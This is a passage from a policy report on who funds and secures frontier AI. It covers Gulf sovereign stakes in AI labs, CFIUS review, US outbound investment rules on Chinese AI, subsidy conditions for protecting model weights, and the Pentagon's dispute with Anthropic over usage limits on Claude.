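Large investors sometimes bargain for contractual rights instead. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. No Gulf fund has been publicly reported to have obtained comparable rights, but OpenAI's investor agreements are not public.

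It is harder to find out what information the funds receive. Investors in private companies usually see the accounts, and MGX's directors noted strong revenue growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI when they reviewed their investments in October 2026. A fund that sees the accounts of three rivals knows more about each company's finances than the other two do. This knowledge is commercially valuable, but it wouldn't help anyone copy a model. Nobody has published evidence that a Gulf fund received technical secrets through its shares.

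Goodwill is even harder to document. In November 2025 xAI and HUMAIN announced that they would build a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia, and three months later HUMAIN invested its $3 billion in xAI. The data centre deal can't have been a simple reward for that investment, because it was announced first, but the companies may have negotiated both together. Whatever voting rights HUMAIN received, they seem minor compared with a data centre of that size.

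### How Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic first had to decide about Gulf money in 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its nearly 8% stake in the company. CNBC reported at the time that Anthropic ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer on national security grounds. But a company linked to Mubadala bought about $500 million of the shares. The money went to FTX's creditors, not Anthropic, so Anthropic could still say it had not raised money from the Gulf.

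In a message to employees on 20 July 2025, which WIRED obtained, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that he thought the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. He accepted that taking it would enrich "dictators". But he considered "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a difficult principle to run a business on, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. Rival laboratories were already taking the money, so a refusal by Anthropic alone would not keep Gulf states out of the industry.

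Amodei still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf because they would give authoritarian governments part of the AI supply chain, which they could use for military power or as leverage over democracies. He thought a purely financial investment would not do this, but he acknowledged that a fund that might invest again has some soft power, because a company that hopes for its money may find other requests harder to refuse. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to such requests, and refusing them if a fund made them.

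Qatar joined the September 2025 round less than two months later. In October, Amodei met MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, during a tour of the Middle East, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Held Funding Talks With MGX During Mideast Tour* (2025). MGX then took part in both of Anthropic's 2026 rounds and bought more shares at the listing. In May, MGX said it was excited to support Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research", along with more computing capacity and new products, The National (2026) reported.

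Critics see a double standard. In May 2026 Anthropic argued in a policy paper that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI, using the Chinese Communist Party as its main example. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, objected that the paper left out Abu Dhabi's stake in the company, although Abu Dhabi is an authoritarian monarchy. Anthropic declined to comment, so Amodei's leaked message remains the fullest defence of the decision.

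That defence holds up fairly well on formal control. A 1% shareholder can't outvote the founders, and Anthropic's policy against China doesn't depend on who owns its shares. The defence is weaker on soft power. Abu Dhabi may be missing from the paper because Anthropic avoids offending an investor, or just because the paper was about China. Outsiders can't tell which. The pressure has probably eased since the listing, for which Bloomberg reported orders for nearly seven times the shares on offer. With that much demand, Anthropic doesn't need any one fund's money. It was in a much weaker position when Amodei wrote in July 2025.

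### When the United States can review a stake

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury secretary, reviews foreign investments in American businesses for risks to national security. If a Gulf state's fund wanted to buy 4% of Bramble for $400 million, the committee's lawyers would work through several questions.

1. **Would the fund control Bramble?** Control means the power to decide important matters, such as selling the main assets, closing a site or dismissing senior managers, even if the investor never uses that power. No percentage settles the question. A purely passive investor with 10% of the votes or less is exempt from this part of the rules, but a fund with 4% and a contractual veto over Bramble's budget might well have control.
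2. **If not, is Bramble a sensitive business?** It is if it makes certain export-controlled technology, runs critical infrastructure, or holds certain kinds of personal data, usually on more than a million people. A chip designer would often qualify through its technology. A chatbot company might qualify because users tell it about their health.
3. **Would the fund get any special access?** CFIUS can review even a 1% stake in a sensitive business if the investor gets technical information that isn't public, a seat or observer's place on the board, or a part in decisions about the technology or data beyond voting its shares. Financial accounts don't count as technical information.
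4. **Must the parties tell CFIUS?** Filing is usually voluntary. It becomes compulsory if a foreign state owns at least 49% of an investor that is getting at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business, or if Bramble's technology would need an export licence to go to the investor. CFIUS can also open a case itself, including after the deal has closed.

CFIUS answers a short filing within 30 days. A full one starts a 45-day review, which CFIUS can follow with a 45-day investigation and, in extraordinary circumstances, 15 more days. If CFIUS refers the case to the president, he has another 15 days to decide whether to block the deal. A case can therefore take up to 120 days, or longer if the parties withdraw and file again, which they often do.

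Most cases end without a ban. CFIUS can instead require the fund to give up a board seat, keep its staff out of Bramble's laboratories, or accept an American security officer and an outside auditor. The terms must address a risk created by the investment itself, so CFIUS couldn't use a Gulf fund's purchase to make Bramble test its models for accidents that would be just as likely under American owners.

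Screening can lead foreign investors in chip companies to sell their shares or accept shares without voting rights. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the US government had forced a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, to sell its shares in Rain AI, a Californian chip start-up. In 2024, G42's plan to buy $335 million of shares in the American chipmaker Cerebras led to a CFIUS review that delayed Cerebras's stock market listing. The companies changed the deal to give G42 non-voting shares, and CFIUS cleared it in March 2025.

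The Cerebras settlement dealt with G42's votes. But G42 had also provided 87% of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024, which surely gave it more influence than a small block of votes would have. CFIUS has no general power over who a company's customers are.

A stake like MGX's in Anthropic would probably escape CFIUS review if it brings no board rights and no technical information. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so the public might not know if a review took place, let alone what terms it led to.

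#### A faster route for trusted investors

President Trump ordered a fast track in February 2025 for investors from allied and partner countries, on condition that they distance themselves from China and other adversaries. The Treasury announced in May 2025 that it would collect information from such investors before they filed, so that frequent investors would not have to explain their ownership each time. It later named the scheme the Known Investor Program. CFIUS already generally exempts qualifying investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand from its reviews of non-controlling stakes, but the Gulf states don't have that exemption.

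The scheme makes sense for facts about the investor, which change slowly. It helps less with the rights in each deal, since a fund might be a passive investor in one laboratory and ask for an observer's seat at another. Trump's order also directed officials to stop using open-ended agreements and to prefer specific steps that companies can finish by a set date. Selling a Chinese holding is such a step, but keeping a fund's staff away from Bramble's technical files requires supervision for as long as the fund owns the shares.

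### What the funds promise voluntarily

Sovereign wealth funds have their own code of conduct, the Santiago Principles. A group of funds agreed on the 24 principles in Santiago, Chile, in 2008, with help from the International Monetary Fund, after several Western governments had become nervous about state investors. The principles ask a fund to:

- publish its purpose and explain how its managers are independent of the government that owns it
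- invest on financial grounds, and disclose any other considerations that affect its choices
- publish its general approach to voting its shares
- avoid using privileged government information or improper government influence to compete with private investors.

The principles would help outsiders a good deal if every fund followed them closely, but funds assess their own compliance and face no penalty for falling short. A general voting policy also doesn't reveal what a fund's chair says to a chief executive in private.

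MGX doesn't fit the principles well. Qatar's fund and Mubadala belong to IFSWF, the association that promotes the principles, but Mubadala's membership doesn't bind MGX, a separate company it helped found. Even if MGX adopted the principles in full, its chair would still be the government's national security adviser. The principles allow a government to appoint the people who oversee a fund, as long as it leaves individual investments to the managers. With the security adviser as chair, it is hard to see how an outsider could check that.

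### Investment in America, chips in the Gulf

The Gulf states' largest gains may have come from agreements between governments. In March 2025 the Emirates pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. In May the two countries announced an AI partnership and a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, and to align its security rules with American ones to keep chips from leaking to other countries. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

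The promise to match is loose because buying existing data centres counts as investing in them, even though a purchase doesn't by itself add chips to American capacity. MGX and its partners bought Aligned Data Centers, an American company, for roughly $40 billion and committed another $5 billion for expansion. The two governments haven't published a method for deciding which investments match which Emirati data centres.

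The United States kept the most useful power, which is control over export licences for advanced chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and HUMAIN each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. That many chips would draw roughly 70 megawatts, less than a fiftieth of the planned campus's power. G42 will need many more approvals, and American officials can ask for something in return each time.

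American officials have used their control over chip exports as leverage before. In 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 under an agreement that both governments supported. American officials had worried about G42's links with China, and around that time G42 removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments. Gulf money is not publicly known to have caused a change of this size at any American laboratory. In these dealings, the United States seems to have had more influence through its chips than the Gulf states had through their investments.

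#### Who runs the machines

The first large project on the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. Hancock reports that the first Nvidia chips for the campus arrived in May 2026 and that the first 200 megawatts should be running by the end of the year.

American operation gives real protection, because OpenAI and Oracle can decide who gets an account, watch for misuse and shut a customer out. But a state that controls the land, the electricity and the police can always get into the building. If OpenAI runs its best models in Abu Dhabi, copies of them will sit on machines there, and a skilled intruder left alone with those machines can attack them in ways a hacker overseas can't. The detailed security terms are not public, so outsiders can't check who may enter the computer halls,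 what happens to a broken chip, or whether the Americans could disable the machines if the Emirati government seized them.

Trump's business interests add to the doubts about how the Emirates got its chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurency company. They signed days before Trump took office in 2025, and the chip agreement followed four months later. The White House denied any conflict of interest, and no published evidence shows that the chip agreement was made in exchange for the investment. CFIUS would have been little help, because it looks for foreign influence over sensitive American businesses and the worry here was foreign influence over the president, to whom CFIUS reports.

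#### What the war with Iran showed

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. Within days, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from putting out fires. Cloud companies split each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. Amazon's Emirates region has three zones, and the strikes impaired two of them at once. Separate zones protect well against a burst pipe or a local power cut, which rarely affects two zones together, but an enemy can attack them all.

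In April Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened to destroy Stargate UAE. Putting 5 gigawatts of capacity on one campus makes it a more attractive target and more worth defending. Air defences might stop most drones, but a few that hit the transformers or cooling equipment could leave thousands of undamaged chips unusable for months. The United States would then have another reason to enter a war in the Gulf, or to stay in one.

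The war did not deter investors. MGX closed its $49 billion fund four months after the first strikes, and work on the campus continued. Investors can spread their losses over many companies, but OpenAI's customers would need spare machines elsewhere, and a company short of chips is unlikely to leave many idle as backup.

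## Do limits on outgoing investment slow a rival's AI?

Since January 2025, US outbound investment rules have limited what American investors may fund in Chinese AI, and the government is now preparing a much broader ban.

China has plenty of its own money, including large state venture funds, so withholding American capital alone may do little. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the rule now in force, says that American investments are "often more valuable than their capital alone". A well-known Californian fund can help a start-up recruit engineers, find customers and avoid beginners' mistakes, and its name reassures other investors. The case for the rule depends on whether these benefits matter much and whether Chinese companies can get them elsewhere.

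### What the present rule bans

The rule covers American citizens, residents and companies, and foreign funds that they control or manage. It applies when they buy shares in a Chinese company, form a joint venture with one, or lend to one on terms that include a share of profits or a board seat. A company counts as Chinese if it is incorporated or has its headquarters or main place of business in China, Hong Kong or Macau, or if Chinese owners hold at least half of it. How the rule treats an AI investment depends on what the company develops.

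| What the Chinese company develops | Treatment of the investment |
|---|---|
| AI designed only for, or intended for, military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | Banned |
| A model trained with more than 10^25 operations | Banned |
| A model trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequences such as DNA | Banned |
| AI designed for military, intelligence or surveillance use among other uses | The investor must report it |
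| AI intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | The investor must report it |
| A model trained with more than 10^23 operations | The investor must report it |

A deal that would otherwise need only a report becomes illegal if the company is on certain government blacklists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List.

Reporting a deal gives officials information about American investment but no power to stop it. Investors have until 30 days after a deal closes to report it, and they may hear nothing back except an automatic receipt. Unlike CFIUS, the Treasury doesn't approve or reject individual deals under this rule, though it can exempt a banned one in the national interest.

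The largest exception is for publicly traded shares. Americans can buy them on any exchange in the world, as long as they get no more than the usual protections for small shareholders. They can also put up to $2 million into a foreign venture fund that backs Chinese AI, or more if the fund agrees by contract not to use their money for such deals. These exceptions fit the Treasury's reasoning, since someone who buys shares through a broker does not help the company hire engineers.

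The maximum civil fine is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Deliberate violations can lead to a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison. The Treasury can also force an investor to sell a stake that it bought illegally.

### A fund considers a Chinese developer

Suppose Alder, a fictional American venture fund, wants to buy 5% of Lotus, a fictional model developer in Hangzhou, for $20 million and take a board seat. Because Alder is American, Lotus is Chinese and Alder would be buying shares, the rule applies unless Lotus's work falls outside it.

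Alder's lawyers first ask who will use the models. Lotus says it sells to banks and online shops. Alder can't just take its word, because the rule treats investors as knowing whatever a reasonable inquiry would have revealed. A contract to build surveillance software for the police would probably make the deal illegal, but the lawyers find none, and Lotus is not on a blacklist.

They then estimate the training computation. A common approximation is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. Lotus's largest model has 40 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens:

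6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24

This is 36 times the reporting threshold but only about a third of the threshold for the ban. Lotus isn't listed on an exchange, so the exception for public shares doesn't apply. Alder can make the investment but must report it within 30 days.

A year later Lotus trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Alder can't buy more shares in the next funding round, but it can keep the ones it has. Alder's partner can also stay on the board, so Lotus keeps the advice and contacts that the rule is supposed to withhold. If Lotus then lists in Hong Kong, Alder can buy shares again on the exchange, as long as the purchase brings no special rights.

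### The COINS Act and a ban on funding any Chinese AI

The present rule began as a 2023 order by President Biden, which a later president could have revoked. In December 2025 Congress gave it a statutory basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) explains that the act runs for seven years. The act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the covered technologies, and Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the covered countries. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for U.S. Outbound Investment Regime* (2026) notes that China remains the main target because sanctions already stop Americans from investing in most of the added countries.

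The Treasury proposed rules under the act on 22 October 2026. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) explains that they would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. They would also ban investment in much of Chinese biotechnology. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* reports that the Treasury dropped the computation thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for one number to identify the advanced models. The new definition of an AI system covers anything that runs on a model, including software agents, driverless cars and drones. Under the proposed rules, Alder could not have made even its first investment in Lotus.

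The ban would be simpler to apply, since nobody would have to estimate the size of training runs from the developer's own figures. But it would treat a company that makes robot vacuum cleaners much like one that trains the largest models in China. Officials would also lose the reports they now use to track American money in Chinese AI, because the deals that investors now report would be banned.

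The proposal keeps the exception for publicly traded shares and exempts investments of $50,000 or less (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*). The public can comment until 7 December 2026, and the Treasury must issue final rules by 13 March 2027. The current rule stays in force until then, and the new one will not be retroactive, according to the law firm Wiley in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*.

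### Europe is still gathering information

In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments outside the EU in chips, AI and quantum technology. The recommendation isn't binding and doesn't stop any deal. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb says that member states were to send interim reports in July 2025 and final ones by June 2026, and that none of the interim reports is public.

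A German fund could therefore buy the stake in Lotus that Alder had to refuse. The Congressional Research Service reports that some American business groups worry that foreign firms will take their place in China, and Gulf investors might do so. In 2024 Prosperity7, the Saudi Aramco fund that had to sell its shares in Rain AI, joined a funding round of roughly $400 million for Zhipu, a Chinese model developer. The COINS Act directs American officials to press allies for similar rules, and Rhodium Group expects them to use trade deals to do so.

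### American money left before the rule arrived

Americans used to be important investors in Chinese AI. Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in 2023 that US investors had joined 401 of 2,299 deals in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. Those 401 deals were worth $40.2 billion, or 37% of all the money raised. That total includes what Chinese and other investors put into the same rounds, so the American contribution was smaller, perhaps much smaller. Deals with an American investor averaged $100 million, compared with $37 million for the others. American backing may have helped companies raise more, or American funds may have picked companies that were already raising a lot.

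Venture deals in China with American investors fell 71%, from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook figures that Reuters published in August 2023. This drop came before Biden signed his order and more than two years before the rule took effect. The figures cover all industries, but AI start-ups faced many of the same pressures. The Chinese government had cracked down on its technology companies and made foreign listings harder, China's economy had slowed, and US interest rates were rising.

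The US government may still have contributed to the fall. Members of Congress had been discussing limits on outgoing investment for years, and a fund that expects a ban has good reason to leave early. Sequoia Capital announced in June 2023, two months before the order, that it would split off its Chinese business. No published study seems to separate the effect of the rules from the effects of China's own downturn and policies. A convincing study could compare Chinese AI start-ups with Chinese start-ups that had relied just as heavily on American funds but were in industries the rules don't cover.

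The best evidence since the rule took effect is the number of reports sent to the U.S. Department of the Treasury. The Treasury had predicted 318 a year, or about 556 over 21 months. It received about 100, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The rule may have deterred investors, but the forecast was based on deals from 2021 to 2023 and may have been too high. Some investors also failed to report.

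Amidi, the parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, was the first company the Treasury fined under its outbound investment rule. A Chinese fund that Amidi controls had put $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai company that makes AI for robots, and Amidi didn't report the deal (*Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026)). The $200,000 fine was more than twice the investment, which should get the attention of other small investors. But it is the only penalty the Treasury has announced, it was for failing to report a deal, and nobody has shown that the rule delayed a Chinese model.

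### DeepSeek and the Hong Kong listings

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models unsettled American investors in January 2025, did not need American venture capital to build them. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also co-founded the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for the work. High-Flyer had already bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the problem and that money never had been.

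DeepSeek also shows how poorly the computation thresholds fit. Its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At that level, an American fund investing in the developer of China's most famous model would only have had to report the investment, unless the fund knew of a military or surveillance use.

Few Chinese developers have a hedge fund behind them. Zhipu and another developer, MiniMax, were losing a lot of money when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu raised about $560 million and MiniMax about $620 million. Together, they raised roughly as much as American venture investors put into Chinese technology start-ups in the first seven months of 2023, which was $1.2 billion according to the same PitchBook figures.

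The exception for public shares matters most for companies like these. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, so an American fund can't buy its shares privately, but any American can buy them on the exchange. A company receives money when investors buy new shares at its listing, but not when they buy from another shareholder. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2026) explains that Americans can agree to buy new shares before the listing, as long as they receive them afterwards. The rule is therefore much more effective at denying a listed company American contacts than American money.

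The president could close part of this gap under the COINS Act, which lets him bar Americans from buying significant amounts of shares or debt in Chinese companies with large defence or surveillance businesses. Such a ban wouldn't cover a developer that sells only to ordinary companies.

### Manus from both sides

Manus, a software agent that browses the web and writes reports, became a problem for both governments. Butterfly Effect, the start-up that developed Manus, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In April 2025 the Californian fund Benchmark led a $75 million investment in it.

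Semafor reported the following month that the Treasury was looking into the deal. Benchmark's lawyers had concluded that the rule didn't apply, because Butterfly Effect's parent company was registered in the Cayman Islands and Manus ran on models that other companies had developed. The first argument is the weaker one, since a company whose main place of business is in China counts as Chinese wherever it is registered. The second has some support in the rule's text, which covers a company that builds on someone else's model only if it does something like substantially modifying that model. The Treasury has not announced a penalty.

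That summer Manus moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it in December for more than $2 billion. The American rule allows such a purchase if the buyer acquires every Chinese-owned share and the company is no longer Chinese afterwards. This makes sense from Washington's point of view, because a full purchase brings the engineers and software to an American company, while a minority stake might strengthen a Chinese one.

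The Chinese government objected for much the same reason. It opened an investigation soon after Meta announced the deal, and in spring 2026 it ordered the companies to undo it on national security grounds, even though Manus had moved to Singapore. Meta maintained that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law", as *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports. But by June it had cut Manus off from its data, and the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). Manus is now independent again under its original founders (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026).

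The Treasury's proposal would make such a move less useful on the American side as well. Rhodium Group reads it as covering any company whose management a Chinese citizen can direct, wherever the company is based. That would stop founders from avoiding the rule by changing only their company's address. It would also cut off American investment to Chinese founders who want to leave China, which removes one of their reasons for going.

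### Money or chips?

Chips appear to constrain China's leading AI developers more than money does. Large companies can pay for AI out of their other businesses. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than five times the value of all the 2022 venture deals in China that included an American investor. Extra money doesn't help a company much if it can't buy the chips it wants, and when several companies are short of chips, extra money mostly raises the price of those already in the country.

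Money matters more to a young company with no rich parent company and no prospect of listing soon. An outbound ban could slow such a company by months, or stop it from starting, if Chinese, Gulf and European investors don't replace the American money. Some of those companies might have become important, and nobody can count the ones that never started. But most American venture money had already left China, so the proposed ban would block little investment, and it would probably slow China's AI much less than an effective limit on chips.

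## Can governments buy security through subsidies, land and contracts?

Governments give AI and chip companies grants, sites for data centres and large contracts, and they can ask for something in return, a practice called conditionality. The company has to agree to the terms, so what a government can get depends on what it offers and on whether it can tell if the company complies.

### The arithmetic of a condition

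Suppose the government wants Bramble to guard its model weights better. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The extra security would cost Bramble $170 million over ten years and make a theft five percentage points less likely. A theft would cost Bramble $1 billion, so the measures would save it $50 million on average, which is $120 million less than they cost. Bramble therefore has no financial reason to take them. But a theft would also cost the rest of the country $10 billion, because a hostile state would have the model, so the measures would save the rest of the country $500 million on average.

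The government offers Bramble a site with a grid connection if it agrees to the extra security. The site lets Bramble open a data centre a year earlier, which is worth $300 million to it. Bramble comes out $180 million ahead and signs.

Once the data centre is running, though, Bramble could save $120 million by neglecting the security. Suppose the penalty for breaking its promise is $300 million. Inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing, and if they do, officials have a 60% chance of imposing the penalty. Bramble's expected loss is 0.5 × 0.6 × $300 million, or $90 million, which is less than the $120 million it would save.

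A company that cares only about money will accept a condition and keep to it if

C < B and C < p × L,

where C is the cost of complying, B is the benefit compared with the company's best alternative, p is the chance that the government both discovers a breach and punishes it, and L is what the punishment costs. Many companies keep promises for other reasons, such as their reputation, but a government that pays for security shouldn't have to rely on that.

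Surprise inspections that raised the chance of discovery to 70% would bring Bramble's expected loss to $126 million, just enough to make it comply. A penalty of $450 million would also work. Threatening to cut off the power might be less effective, because Bramble would know that officials would hesitate to shut down a data centre that hospitals use.

The value of the government's site also depends on Bramble's alternatives. If a private landowner offers a site that would open only two months later, the government's site is worth $50 million to Bramble, and Bramble will turn down any condition that costs more than that.

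### Chip subsidies and federal land

The CHIPS Act, the American law that provided Intel's grants, limits how far companies that take its subsidies may expand in countries of concern, and lets the government recover money from those that break the rules. This limit is fairly easy to enforce because a new chip factory is hard to hide. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a laboratory lets too many employees copy its model weights.

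The government must also be willing to enforce its terms. It gave up most of its conditions on Intel's grants in exchange for shares in the company, and conditions that officials can trade away give the public little lasting protection.

Land has become a more valuable incentive as data centres have grown. In a submission to the White House's science office, Anthropic (2025) projected that training a single leading model would require about five gigawatts of power by 2027. It asked the government to speed up permits and consider putting data centres and power plants on federal land. It also warned that companies might otherwise build in countries offering cheap energy, where their models would be easier to steal. A government could address both concerns by offering domestic sites on condition that companies protect the models there.

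An American executive order of January 2025 required developers building data centres on federal sites to secure and evaluate AI models, but the government later revoked it. An executive order is a weak basis for a ten-year security programme because the next president can cancel it. A signed lease is more durable because neither side can normally change it alone. If a developer's lease requires yearly inspections, the developer must still allow them after the order is revoked, unless the government agrees to release it from that duty.

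### What a security condition would name

An agreement that requires "good security" is hard to enforce. One way to make it precise is to define security levels by the attacker the company must be able to stop. The costs below are invented and exclude anything Bramble would spend for its own benefit.

| Attacker | What the company would have to do | Net cost to Bramble over ten years |
|---|---|---|
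| A criminal using known methods | Update software promptly, require strong passwords, watch for intruders | Nothing, because it would do this anyway |
| An organised group with help from an employee | Keep few copies of the weights, require two people to approve access, vet staff | $120 million |
| A foreign intelligence service with years to prepare | Isolate the machines, guard the buildings, inspect the hardware, restrict what researchers can reach | $900 million |

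The cost rises steeply because an intelligence service can try many routes at once, such as bribing an engineer, tampering with a chip before delivery or breaking into a supplier. Much of the expense may come from slower research. If Bramble spends $1 billion a year on research and its staff lose 5% of their time to security procedures, that alone costs $500 million over ten years.

The $300 million site could therefore pay for the second level but not the third. The government could offer more, or legally require the third level from every company whose models are dangerous enough. A legal requirement would also keep a careful company from falling behind less careful rivals.

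American agencies already buy cloud services according to security grades. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude had approval at the highest grades for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. Anthropic also obtained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. But these approvals concern government information and work, so a company could obtain them for the model it sells to the army and still keep its commercial models on less secure machines.

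In its submission, Anthropic asked the government to close part of this gap by having the national standards institute write cyber and physical security standards for the computers that train and run AI, and by having agencies reward better security through their purchasing requirements. Purchasing requirements could work well for a company that earns a lot from the government, but they would do little to change one that sells mostly to consumers and can do without federal contracts.

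Testing before release is also currently voluntary. MeriTalk reports that a June 2026 order lets developers give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release, so officials can check for national security and cybersecurity risks. Agencies could make participation a condition of buying from a developer.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the best-documented dispute over AI contract terms, the supplier, Anthropic, had restricted how the government could use its model, Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

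The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. In the formula, p was close to zero unless a contractor or a journalist told the company about a breach. The limits depended mostly on the Pentagon's willingness to honour its contract.

The Pentagon still wanted the two restrictions removed. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

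Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

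Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, explained the designation in a four-page memo. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that he cited the refusal, Anthropic's ability to change its models, and an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this last episode was a misunderstanding.

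#### Why losing the contract was not enough

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) compares Anthropic's $200 million contract with the company's annualized revenue, which was $14 billion in February and more than $30 billion by April. Spread over two years, the contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or 0.7% of the February figure. Anthropic could afford to lose that, and it said that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose.

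The ban on contractors was a far bigger threat. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of its revenue comes from companies that also supply the military. If that share was a tenth, the ban put $1.4 billion a year at risk in February, 14 times the value of the contract. Anthropic gave the courts evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

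Some customers rewarded Anthropic for the refusal. Claude became the most popular free app on Apple's American chart on 28 February, and some people uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service could not tell whether the dispute would do Anthropic much financial harm. Its record listing in November suggests that the dispute didn't cripple the company, though it may still have lost a lot of business.

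### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. It won in California in August 2026 and lost in Washington in September.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or similar subversion | Any manipulation that could stop a product from working, whatever the motive |
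| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Much of the government's case had relied on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. By August the government had dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic right after calling it a security threat.

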